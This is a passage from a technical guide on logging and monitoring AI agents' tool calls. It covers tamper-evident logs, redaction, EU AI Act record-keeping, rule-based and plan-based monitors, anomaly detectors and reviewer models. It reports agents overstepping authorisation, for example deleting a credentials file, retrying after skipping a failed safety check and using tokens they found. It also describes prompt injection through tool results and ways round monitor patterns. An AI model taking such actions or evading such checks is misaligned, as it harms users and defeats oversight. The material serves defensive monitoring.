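  }
}
```

The outermost name, `branch-cleaner`, is the agent now acting for Maria, and the name nested inside it, `repo-helper`, is the agent that acted before it. The identity service signs the token, so a subagent can't change the names without invalidating the signature. The logger should therefore copy the user and agent fields from a token it has verified, never from the text of a prompt. This matters most when an agent has been compromised, because it can cause other agents to do things it has no permission to do itself. Wang, Pei and colleagues list the improper passing of authorisation between agents as a security failure of such systems.

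Approvals belong in the same trace. Podala Narasimha lists actions that nobody can attribute to a requester, a prompt and an approval as a separate threat, and recommends that each request, model call, tool call, resulting change and approval share one trace.

### Hash chains and signatures

Someone with access to the log could change `--delete` to something harmless, or replace Maria's name with a colleague's. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

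For each new record *rᵢ*, the logger does the following:

1. It takes the hash of the previous entry, *hᵢ₋₁*. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
2. It joins that hash to the new record and computes *hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*), where ‖ means placing one after the other.
3. It signs *hᵢ* with a private key, which produces a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key.
4. It stores the record, the hash and the signature together.

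To check the log, an investigator starts at the first record, recomputes every hash and verifies every signature. Suppose record 41 logs the deletion and an insider has edited the command in it. The recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. If the insider replaced the stored hash too, the hash check fails at record 42, because the logger computed that record's hash from record 41's original hash. The insider could recompute every later hash as well, but could not sign the new hashes without the private key. Yuan and colleagues use this construction in AEGIS, with a separate key for each agent.

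If the signing key sits in a file that the agent's shell can read, the agent can rewrite its history and sign the result. A separate service should hold the key, accept new records and refuse to change old ones. Since nobody can add a tool's result to an existing record, the service needs two records for each call, one when the monitor decides and one when the tool returns, with the same call identifier in both. The first record also survives if the agent crashes partway through the call.

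A valid chain proves only that nobody without the key has altered the records since the logger signed them. The records may have been false when the logger wrote them, and the log may be incomplete. Removing a record from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last ten leaves a shorter chain that passes every check. A common remedy is to send the number of records and the latest hash to a system under someone else's control, say once a minute, so that later removals can be detected. A call that never reached the logger leaves no gap in the chain. To find such calls, an investigator needs to compare the log with an independent source, such as the repository server's own list of deleted branches.

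### Fifty turns of repeated context

Logs of prompts grow faster than most people expect, because each prompt repeats the ones before it. Take a run of 50 turns, where a turn is one request to the model and the tool call that follows. Assume that the standing instructions, tool definitions and user's request come to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that each turn adds 2,000 tokens of response and tool result. If *B* is the starting size, *d* the addition per turn and *n* the number of turns, then logging every prompt in full takes

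*nB* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × 1,225 = 2,950,000 tokens.

The run contains only 110,000 tokens of distinct text, so the log stores each token about 27 times on average. At roughly four bytes per token, the log takes 11.8 megabytes, compared with 0.44 if it stored each token once. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would collect about 2.2 terabytes in six months instead of 80 gigabytes. Longer runs repeat more text, so a run with twice as many turns, 100, would take 3.7 times as many tokens, or 10.9 million.

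The logger can avoid storing duplicates by saving each message once, under its hash, and recording for every request the ordered list of hashes that made up the prompt. An investigator can then rebuild any prompt exactly, including one from which the agent program had dropped an early message. Tool definitions are also worth logging, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. OpenTelemetry advises against recording them in full by default because of their size, but the logger can store them by the same method.

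Sampling is riskier. In *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) suggest recording a statistical sample of agents' activity and recording more after an anomaly. A sample is enough to estimate how slow or expensive agents are. But a log that keeps a random tenth of all runs has a 90% chance of missing the one that deleted the branches, and recording more after an anomaly helps only if something detects the anomaly. A record like the one at the start of this section takes up about a kilobyte, so a company can keep one for every tool call and save space by storing less of the prompt text.

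### Secrets and redaction

Prompts contain whatever the agent reads, including customers' names, private messages and passwords. If an agent searches configuration files for credentials, as one in Anthropic's incident log did, every credential it finds appears in a tool result, then in the next prompt and the API log, where anyone who can read the log can use it.

Replacing each secret with a label computed from the secret and a key that the logger holds preserves more evidence than replacing it with `[REDACTED]`. The same token always gets the same label, such as `[token:7f3a]`, so an investigator can match its appearances without learning the token. Using `[REDACTED]` for every secret can destroy this evidence. Suppose the agent reads a file that contains an access token and later runs a command with an access token in it. If both appear as `[REDACTED]`, the investigator can't tell whether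 the agent used its own token or the one it had just found, which may be what they most need to know.

Labels don't help when a filter removes prose. If the filter removes the text of customer feedback to protect the customers, it also removes any instruction an attacker planted there. Cutting long messages short can also remove the instruction, because an attacker can put a page of filler before it. The filter should change only the logged copy. If it ran before the policy check, the monitor would have to judge an incomplete command.

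For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span, as `log.prompt_ref` does in the example. The company can then let many engineers read the tool-call records but only a few investigators read the prompts, and it can delete the prompts sooner. Arguments and results may also contain secrets, so they need the labels or should go in the restricted store. Wang, who writes for a company that sells an AI gateway, sensibly advises deciding before turning recording on who may read the content, where it may go and how long it will be kept.

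Deleting text conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a customer's message from a signed record would break every check after it. Instead, the logger can hash the message together with a random value, put only that hash in the chained record, and keep the message and the random value in the separate store. The company can then delete both without breaking the chain. The random value prevents someone from recovering a short message by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

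### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has logging rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, but as of December 2026 they don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley reports, and postponed them with six days to spare. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives two new dates:

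- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

The Council's text gives as reasons the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logging events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let the organisation using it follow its operation. The article doesn't mention prompts or tool calls. Its only detailed list is for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the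 people who verified the result.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. An agent that tidies a code repository would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

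EU data protection law already applies to personal data in agents' logs, whatever the agent's risk class. The amended AI Act confirms that this law covers personal data processed under the Act. Data protection law requires a company to have a purpose for keeping personal data and to delete the data when it is no longer needed for that purpose, so a company cannot lawfully keep every prompt forever in case it is useful later.

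*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions may still fall short of Article 12. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and human oversight that nobody really exercised, and such a log captures none of these. Article 12 is vague enough that regulators could require less. Still, if an agent's calls sometimes wait for approval, it takes little extra work to record who approved each call, how long they took and exactly what was on their screen. If Maria clicked "allow" on a dialog that displayed only `bash`, she had no chance to notice that the branches were shared.

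## Signals that rules, plans and statistics can catch

To decide whether to stop a tool call, a monitor can start with the text of the call itself, which requires the least context. Comparing the call with a plan for the user's task requires more, and detecting a loop requires the record of a whole session. Code can do most of this without a second language model reviewing each call, so these checks can cover all of an agent's traffic, although each also flags some harmless activity.

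### The content of one call

AEGIS, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, judges each call on its own in three stages:

1. **Extract the strings.** Arguments can contain lists and objects nested inside one another, and an attacker can bury a dangerous string where a shallow check won't reach it. AEGIS pulls out every string down to 32 levels, up to a total of 10,000. If it has to stop early, it treats the call as suspicious.
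2. **Scan them.** It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as SQL injection (slipping extra commands into a database query), private key files and large uploads to outside addresses. The arguments count for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name doesn't protect a call that deletes a table.
3. **Apply the policy.** It checks the call against written rules in JSON Schema, a format for describing what a piece of data may contain.

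AEGIS blocks any call that breaks a rule. If any other call matches a high-risk pattern, AEGIS holds it for a person to review. It lets the rest run.

In the evaluation, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The attacks were hand-picked from published techniques of the kind AEGIS's patterns describe, and 48 are too few to predict how it would do against new attacks.

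All six false positives were ordinary SQL queries with an `OR` in their conditions. A classic attack adds `OR 1=1` to a query so that it returns every row, and a request for customers in one region or another can look similar. The false positive rate can therefore differ greatly between agents, even though it averages 1.2%. An agent that only reads files would never trigger this error, while one that writes sales reports could trigger it often. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the affected tool from the pattern and keeping it in force elsewhere.

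Text rules are also easy to get slightly wrong. One sample policy in the AEGIS paper is meant to make a database read-only by rejecting any query that matches `INSERT|UPDATE|DELETE|DROP|ALTER|CREATE|TRUNCATE`. As printed, this rule would allow `drop table audit_log`, because JSON Schema patterns are case-sensitive and SQL commands aren't, though the scan in stage 2 might still catch it. The rule would also reject a harmless search for orders whose status is `'CREATED'`. A database account without write permission is a better control, because it doesn't depend on matching the query's text.

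Shell commands have the same problem. A rule against `git push origin --delete` would also block deletions that users ask for, and it would miss `git push origin :old-login`, which deletes a remote branch too.

### Paths, destinations and credentials

Lists of permitted and forbidden values are more reliable than patterns when there are few possible values. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks the tool or shell command, the file path and the network destination separately. A value on the block list fails, a value on the allow list passes, and anything else counts as ambiguous. The strictest result applies to the whole call, so a command that copies a permitted file to a forbidden host fails.

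ClawGuard also checks for disguised arguments, such as text in Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. It sends these to a person for review instead of classifying them itself. Programs also use Base64 for ordinary purposes such as email attachments, so an agent that sends many attachments would trigger many reviews.

The destination of data is a more informative signal when combined with the amount sent. AEGIS flags transfers of more than 5 kilobytes to an outside address as possible theft. This rule also flags an agent that sends a customer a long report, and an attacker can avoid it by splitting 12 kilobytes into three 4-kilobyte messages.

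Patterns for personal data often match unrelated numbers. The credit card pattern in AEGIS matches any run of 13 to 16 digits, so it also matches the current time in milliseconds, a common timestamp format with 13 digits. Card numbers contain a check digit, and verifying it would remove about nine in ten of these false matches.

Credential misuse is harder to catch, because agents log in to services all the time and a valid token in a call isn't evidence of misbehavior. The monitor has to check whether someone gave the agent that token. It can compute the token's keyed label, described in the section on logging, and compare it with the labels of the tokens issued to the agent. A mismatch would expose an agent that had found somebody else's token in a configuration file and put it in a command. A mismatch would also occur if a user had just pasted in a new token, so it better justifies asking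 about the token than blocking the call. The check misses any token that the command reads from a file as it runs, because that token never appears in the arguments.

### A hold for human approval

Some patterns match too many harmless actions to be used for blocking but are still worth a person's attention. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an agent proposes `kubectl delete pod api-server-7b`, which removes one running copy of a program from a Kubernetes cluster. The deletion is often routine because Kubernetes usually starts a replacement, but it can also interrupt a service.

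AEGIS rates the command high-risk and returns "pending". The code in the agent's process then polls for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. Meanwhile, the agent runs no tools and sends no requests to the model. A reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the pattern that matched, and selects Allow or Block.

### Planted instructions in tool results

A monitor can also scan tool results for planted instructions before they enter the next prompt. Developers often do this with a small classifier, trained only to label text as safe or suspicious. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often such detectors flag harmless results. Its test data came partly from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions.

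The false positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90% across detectors. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results. That would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task has several results and one alarm is enough to end it. A typical false alarm was a password confirmation that contained no instructions.

A detector's performance on web pages is therefore a poor guide to its performance on an agent's tool results. A team should test the detector on results from its own tools, including both harmless results and results that contain real injections.

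### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Whether a company policy allows an action often depends on what has already happened. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles sentences from a written policy into two types of rule for tool calls. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while a condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks it until a condition holds. For example, a team could forbid deleting any branch named `main` and require a recent backup before deleting any other branch.

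To check a precondition, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls or look up the current state. Even then, the rules are the same for everyone, so they can't express that Maria asked for two particular branches to be deleted.

### Fit with a plan

A monitor can also check tool calls against a plan based on the user's request. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes an auditor that does this for every call. A language model writes the plan once per task, which takes a median of 3.6 seconds. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the list of available tools, but no tool results, so an instruction planted in a web page can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary code then checks each call in about six microseconds.

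The plan is a graph in which each step has the tools that may carry it out, a condition on their arguments, and links from the steps that must come first. The model may restrict an argument only to values that the request determines. It may impose an order only if one step needs another's result or the user stated the order.

Suppose Maria writes: "Check whether old-login and old-search have been merged, then delete them from the remote and email priya@example.com a list of the branches that are left." The plan might look like this (the tool names are invented):

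```
Step     Tool                   Condition on the arguments           After
check    check_merged           branch is old-login or old-search    -
delete   delete_remote_branch   branch is old-login or old-search    check
list     list_branches          none                                 delete
email    send_email             only recipient is priya@example.com  list
```

For each call, the auditor does the following:

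1. It finds the available steps, meaning those whose earlier steps are done. A step stays available after the agent has used it, so the agent can repeat it.
2. It looks for an available step that permits the tool. If there is none, it blocks the call, either as unknown (the tool is nowhere in the plan) or as out of order (the tool belongs to a later step).
3. It tests the arguments against the conditions of the matching steps. If they fail, it flags the call for review.
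4. Otherwise it marks the step as done and allows the call.

A run might go like this:

| Proposed call | Available steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `list_branches()` | check | Block: out of order |
| `check_merged("old-login")` | check | Allow |
| `delete_remote_branch("old-login")` | check, delete | Allow |
| `delete_remote_branch("old-search")` | check, delete, list | Allow |
| `delete_remote_branch("new-payments")` | check, delete, list | Flag: wrong branch |
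| `list_branches()` | check, delete, list | Allow |
| `read_file(".env")` | all four | Block: not in the plan |
| `send_email("priya@example.com", …)` | all four | Allow, unless it repeats a recently rejected value |

The auditor correctly stops the agent from deleting `new-payments` and from opening `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. But blocking the first `list_branches` call is a false positive, since listing the branches before changing them is sensible.

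The auditor makes the opposite mistake when it allows the deletion of `old-search`, which the agent never checked. The graph records that a check took place, but not which branch the agent checked or what the result was. Even if the tool had reported that `old-login` contained unmerged work, the auditor would have allowed the agent to delete it, because the auditor's conditions cover only the arguments of the call. A rule like "delete only merged branches" belongs in the deletion tool itself.

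The auditor could flag the email to Priya because, for 30 seconds after rejecting a call, it flags later calls that contain the same values. This check is meant to catch an agent that tries the same thing by another route, but the email has to mention `new-payments` because that branch is still there. Another check blocks calls that would unlock administrative steps, but it never caught a malicious call in Shavit's tests.

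### What the plan catches and what it costs

Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one, the user asked who was invited to a networking event, and the event's description contained an instruction to email an attacker. The plan included only calendar and contact lookups, so the auditor blocked the `send_email` call.

The results below come from 76 test tasks. An attack counts as successful if it worked on the original agent and the auditor would not have flagged its first harmful step. Flagged tasks include blocked ones.

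| What the auditor checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with local lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, with local lookups exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

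Most of the protection comes from the list of tools. About 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, so enforcing the list blocks at least that share of them. Checking the order of tool calls as well nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks blocked and stops about two more attacks in a hundred.

The easiest improvement is to exempt local lookups, which only read the user's own mail, files, calendar and similar data. An injected lookup does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and the auditor still checks those calls. Web page fetches still need a check because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted the fetching tool too, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

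AgentDojo's own tool filter is simpler and does nearly as well. A model chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, and the agent receives only those. Attack success was 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. The agent can adapt to the smaller set of tools from the start, whereas the auditor interrupts it partway through a task. A classifier that detects planted instructions also kept attack success low, at 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of harmless tasks.

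The replays probably overstate the auditor's safety, since a live agent might respond to a block by finding another way to do the same thing. They may also overstate the lost work, because a live agent can often finish the task some other way. The attack rate comes from an old model. When Shavit ran a newer one, GPT-5.2, on 20 attacked tasks without a defence, it followed none of the planted instructions, so the auditor would have had no attacks to prevent.

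Vague requests weaken this method considerably. If the user says only "clean up old branches", the model that writes the plan has to guess what the user meant, just as the agent does. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps put no condition on the arguments. The tests covered planted instructions but not overeager actions, which are often caused entirely by unclear limits.

A second language model can reconsider the calls that the plan rejects. When Shavit's version exempted local lookups and did not check the order of calls, it released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

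### Repeated calls and errors

Some failures consist entirely of permitted calls. It is normal for an agent to rerun a failing test once, but doing so 200 times wastes money.

The simplest cause of a stuck agent is a loop without a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 such loops in 47 of the 6,549 agent projects searched. In one, the program kept requesting a plan from the model until it could parse the answer, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. If the model kept returning malformed plans, the charges would keep growing. A fixed limit on retries is enough here, even if the monitor can't detect why the agent is stuck.

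Limits for a whole session are harder to set. In KQL Search's *Agent*, a log query that David Alonso published in June 2026, a conversation counts as unusual if it meets any of these conditions:

- more than 100 spans (logged operations)
- more than 50 tool calls that use at most two different tools
- more than five spans a minute, on average, over five minutes or more

A coding agent could easily meet all three conditions during normal work, since it mostly uses a shell and a file editor. The 50-turn run from the section on logging would have 101 spans, with 50 for model requests, 50 for tool calls and one for the whole run. These thresholds are a reasonable starting point for a customer service agent that usually makes five calls. The query also counts only spans that carry a conversation identifier, so it would miss nearly all of them if the recording software put the identifier only on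 the top span.

Counting repeated actions is more precise than counting all calls. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced each action to a standard signature and looked for repeats and alternating patterns such as ABAB. They also tracked the share of tool results that were errors and whether recent steps produced any new information.

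What counts as a loop depends on what the signature includes. If it contains only the tool's name, editing a file, running the tests, editing again and testing again is an ABAB loop. If it also includes the arguments, the pattern disappears because the edits differ. An agent waiting for a build to finish repeats exactly the same call, so the monitor should also check whether the result is changing.

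Li and colleagues tried these signals on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. Of the 67 runs that failed to produce a usable answer, 56 had set off at least one warning. On average, those runs spent 58% of their tokens after the first warning, so stopping or redirecting them could have saved a lot. But the paper's totals imply that 27 of the 98 runs with usable answers had set off warnings too. In one of these, three attempts to run code failed after the agent had already found good evidence, and it still gave a usable answer. A rule that stopped every run after three errors would have thrown that answer away. (Some of the 27 may have deserved their warnings, since a grader judged only 12 of 30 sampled usable answers to be correct.)

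### Learning what normal looks like

A team can fit a statistical model to healthy runs and look for departures from it, instead of choosing limits by hand. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that does this with features such as the text of each step, the tool used, delays and errors. The monitor predicts the next step from the previous ones and measures how far off the prediction was.

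One odd step proves little, so the monitor adds up the surprise over time. If *zₜ* is how unusual step *t* is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − κ).

With κ = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 3, a single strange step with *z* = 2.5 raises the total to 2, and normal steps with *z* = 0 then bring it back down. But if every step is mildly strange, with *z* = 1.2, the total rises by 0.7 each time and passes 3 at the fifth step.

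Dubey's monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs, and between 17% and 100% of cascading tool errors. When a tool returned the wrong document, the monitor detected the corrupted content at most 20% of the time, because an agent working from the wrong document still behaves normally.

Normal behaviour also varies by model. Dubey fitted the monitor to one model's runs and then applied it to another model doing matching tasks, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on the new model's runs restored most of its accuracy. It is therefore useful to log which model actually answered, because an unannounced version change by the provider could cause a burst of alarms without any misbehaviour.

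Recomputing an agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share caught to 96%. These checks work only for tasks with a known calculation or a known list of calls.

Statistics on a user's habits can also help catch an intruder whom a plan check would miss. If someone takes over Maria's account, the plans come from the intruder's own requests, so every call fits. In a synthetic test, Shavit compared tool use and timing with each user's earlier sessions and detected 24% of an intruder's calls, at a false positive rate of 5%. Sessions had about 51 calls, so an honest session would trigger two or three false alarms on average.

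### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google combines cheap statistics with a language model in Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents on its own cloud platform, which it offered as a private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it works in three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all traffic for unusual sessions.
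2. A further analysis examines those sessions, decides whether they are a threat and explains why.
3. A closer analysis goes through the individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different starting points until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. With 5,000 items, that would take 50 calls. Each call succeeds, breaks no explicit rule and looks ordinary on its own, but the number of nearly identical calls is unusual.

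The count alone isn't enough to tell whether this is a problem. A warehouse manager taking stock and a competitor copying the catalogue through a public shopping assistant could produce the same 50 calls. The later layers also have the prompts, so they can use what the user asked for and what the agent is supposed to do. If nobody should ever retrieve the whole catalogue, a limit on items per user is simpler and works immediately.

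The service reads logs after the fact, so it adds no delay and can't hold a call. It needs the full text of prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default. Each finding includes a severity, an explanation and recommended actions. Google Cloud's reference documentation also lists a confidence score from 0 to 1 and references to the calls concerned.

A detector for wasted tokens followed in December. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the detector looks for requests for enormous replies, assistants that keep rewriting their last answer without returning to the sources, and users who keep asking for more variations. The first pass checks for signs such as a sharp rise in tokens across replies. Google's Gemini model then reviews the unusual sessions to judge whether the work is legitimate.

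The length of the replies is a better signal than the size of the prompt, because an alarm on prompt size would go off in every long run. In the 50-turn example, the prompt grows from 10,000 tokens to 108,000 although nothing is wrong.

In Google's test on simulated reviews of legal documents, the detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, with no extra false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. Real contract reviews may be less tidy. The checks also run about two minutes behind the conversation, and an agent that makes a call every five seconds would make 24 more in that time. That delay is acceptable for catching a rising bill, but much too long for stopping an agent from deleting a branch.

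### Matching signals to uses

The branch deletion would not have looked statistically unusual, since the agent made only two tool calls and both succeeded. But a runaway retry loop can pass every content check. A team therefore needs several of these signals, and should decide which interventions each one can trigger based on how many false alarms it produces.

| Signal | Evidence needed | Typical false alarm | Suitable use |
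|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the arguments | Full arguments | SQL query with `OR`; timestamp that resembles a card number | Block on narrow patterns, ask a person about broad ones |
| File path or destination | The actual path or host | A new supplier's website | Block by default if the agent needs few destinations |
| Unfamiliar credential | Labels of the tokens issued to the agent | A token the user has just replaced | Hold the call and ask |
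| Planted instruction in a result | Text of the tool result | Password confirmation | Alert only, until tested on the agent's own tools |
| Tool outside the plan | User's request and list of tools | A necessary tool that the plan left out | Block writes and outgoing calls, exempt local lookups |
| Argument outside the plan | A request that names specific values | The same recipient under another address | Send to review |
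| Repeated calls or errors | Ordered calls with arguments and results | Waiting for a build; debugging a failing test | Warn the agent early, with a fixed limit as a backstop |
| Departure from normal runs | Healthy runs by the same agent and model | A new model version | Choose sessions for closer review |
| High volume or token use | Calls and reply lengths per session | Stocktaking; a long contract review | Spending limit, plus review of unusual sessions |

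## Using a second model to review calls and whole runs

A plan check works well when the user has named the branches to delete, but badly when the request is as vague as "clean up old branches", because someone then has to judge what the user meant. Several companies now use a reviewer model for this. It is a second language model that compares the agent's proposed call with the user's messages and allows or blocks the call.

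### The part of authorisation that code can't check

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition of an overeager action. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if both of these hold:

- It isn't in *A*.
- It changes something, or it reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of SSH keys.

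Ordinary code can check the second condition by comparing files or matching paths, but it can't check the first because nobody has written *A* down. *A* is whatever a reasonable person would take the user's one-sentence request to permit.

In the paper's example, a user casually asked Claude Code to clean up a directory with five files. Two were junk, two were ordinary project files, and the fifth, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code deleted all five.

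Anthropic's incident log has more cases like this. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. Another agent prepared to post a script on an outside website to share it for debugging. A third retried a deployment with a flag that skips a safety check after the check had failed. All three commands would have been fine if the user had asked for them.

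In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark built from documented real cases, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before completing the task and 21.6% when it didn't. The benchmark's tasks all offer a way to overstep, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

### Which calls auto mode reviews

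Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented reviewer of this kind. Sending every call to a second model would be slow and expensive, so Anthropic sorts calls into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run immediately. So do calls that match a rule the user has set up to always allow them.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run immediately, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
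3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and file operations elsewhere on the machine go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

The user's own rules are the weak point of the first tier. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, although Anthropic admits its list of them is incomplete. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that they can still let through a destructive argument their author didn't anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends every shell command to the reviewer instead, which adds delay.

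The second tier also has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to certain protected paths, including Claude Code's own configuration, always go to the reviewer.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can write and whether it can use the network, and a reviewer model judges only requests to go outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.

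This arrangement keeps the number of reviews low, and the sandbox's limits apply even to commands that look harmless. But the reviewer never receives harmful actions that the sandbox permits, so an agent could delete a week of unsaved work in the project folder without review.

### A fast yes or no, then a slower decision

Auto mode's reviewer examines each third-tier call up to twice. In the first stage, the model answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, without writing out its reasoning. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers "no", the call runs.

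If the answer is yes, the second stage gives the same model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the provider can reuse nearly all the processing from the first stage instead of repeating it.

Both stages use a fixed set of instructions plus lists of rules that users can edit. The instructions tell the model to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the model should evaluate the script. The rules, which are written in ordinary English, apply in this order:

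1. `hard_deny` rules block a call whatever the user has asked for.
2. `soft_deny` rules block a call unless one of the next two steps clears it.
3. `allow` rules are exceptions to the soft blocks.
4. The user's own message clears any remaining soft block, but only if it directly and specifically describes the action.

Deleting remote branches is a soft block, and the built-in rule requires the user to name both the destructive operation and its target. `git push origin --delete old-login old-search` is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer. The first stage receives the command and Maria's request, "clean up old branches", and should flag the call. In the second stage, the model should find that the rule applies, that no exception covers the call, and that Maria mentioned neither the remote repository nor these two branches, so it blocks the call. If she had written "delete old-login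 and old-search from the remote", the same command should pass.

For the version it described in March 2026, Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents
- 52 real overeager actions, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as pushing code to an untrusted repository, many of them disguised

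| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage flags about 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls and lets the rest run. The second stage reviews the flagged calls, clears about 810 and blocks about 40. Without the second stage, all of the roughly 850 flagged calls would be wrongly blocked, about 21 times as many.

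The second stage also clears some calls that the first stage was right to flag. Of the 1,000 leaks, the first stage misses 18 and the second releases another 39, for a total of 57. Of the 52 overeager actions, the first stage misses three or four and the second releases about five more. The second stage removes roughly 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismisses about 11% of the correct alarms about overeager actions. A team for which a missed call would do more harm could send the first stage's flags to a person, but that person would be asked about up to 85 of every 1,000 harmless calls.

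Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads and project edits, which skip the reviewer. If many were, the false positive rate for shell commands alone could be well above 0.4%.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager cases in OpenAI's own test. That is higher than auto mode's 83%, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

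### Checks on work passed to subagents

When an agent hands work to a subagent, the agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would. If the main agent tells `branch-cleaner` to "delete old-login and old-search from the remote", a reviewer that looks only at the subagent's conversation will find a specific request for that deletion, even though Maria never made one.

Auto mode therefore checks subagents at three points:

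1. **Before the subagent starts**, the reviewer compares the delegated task with what the user asked for, and can block it.
2. **While the subagent works**, each of its actions goes through the same tiers and stages as the main agent's.
3. **When the subagent finishes**, the reviewer goes through its full history of actions. If something looks wrong, it puts a warning in front of the results before the main agent receives them.

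The last check is needed because a subagent can start with a harmless task and then read a planted instruction. The warning may stop the main agent from relying on bad results, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done.

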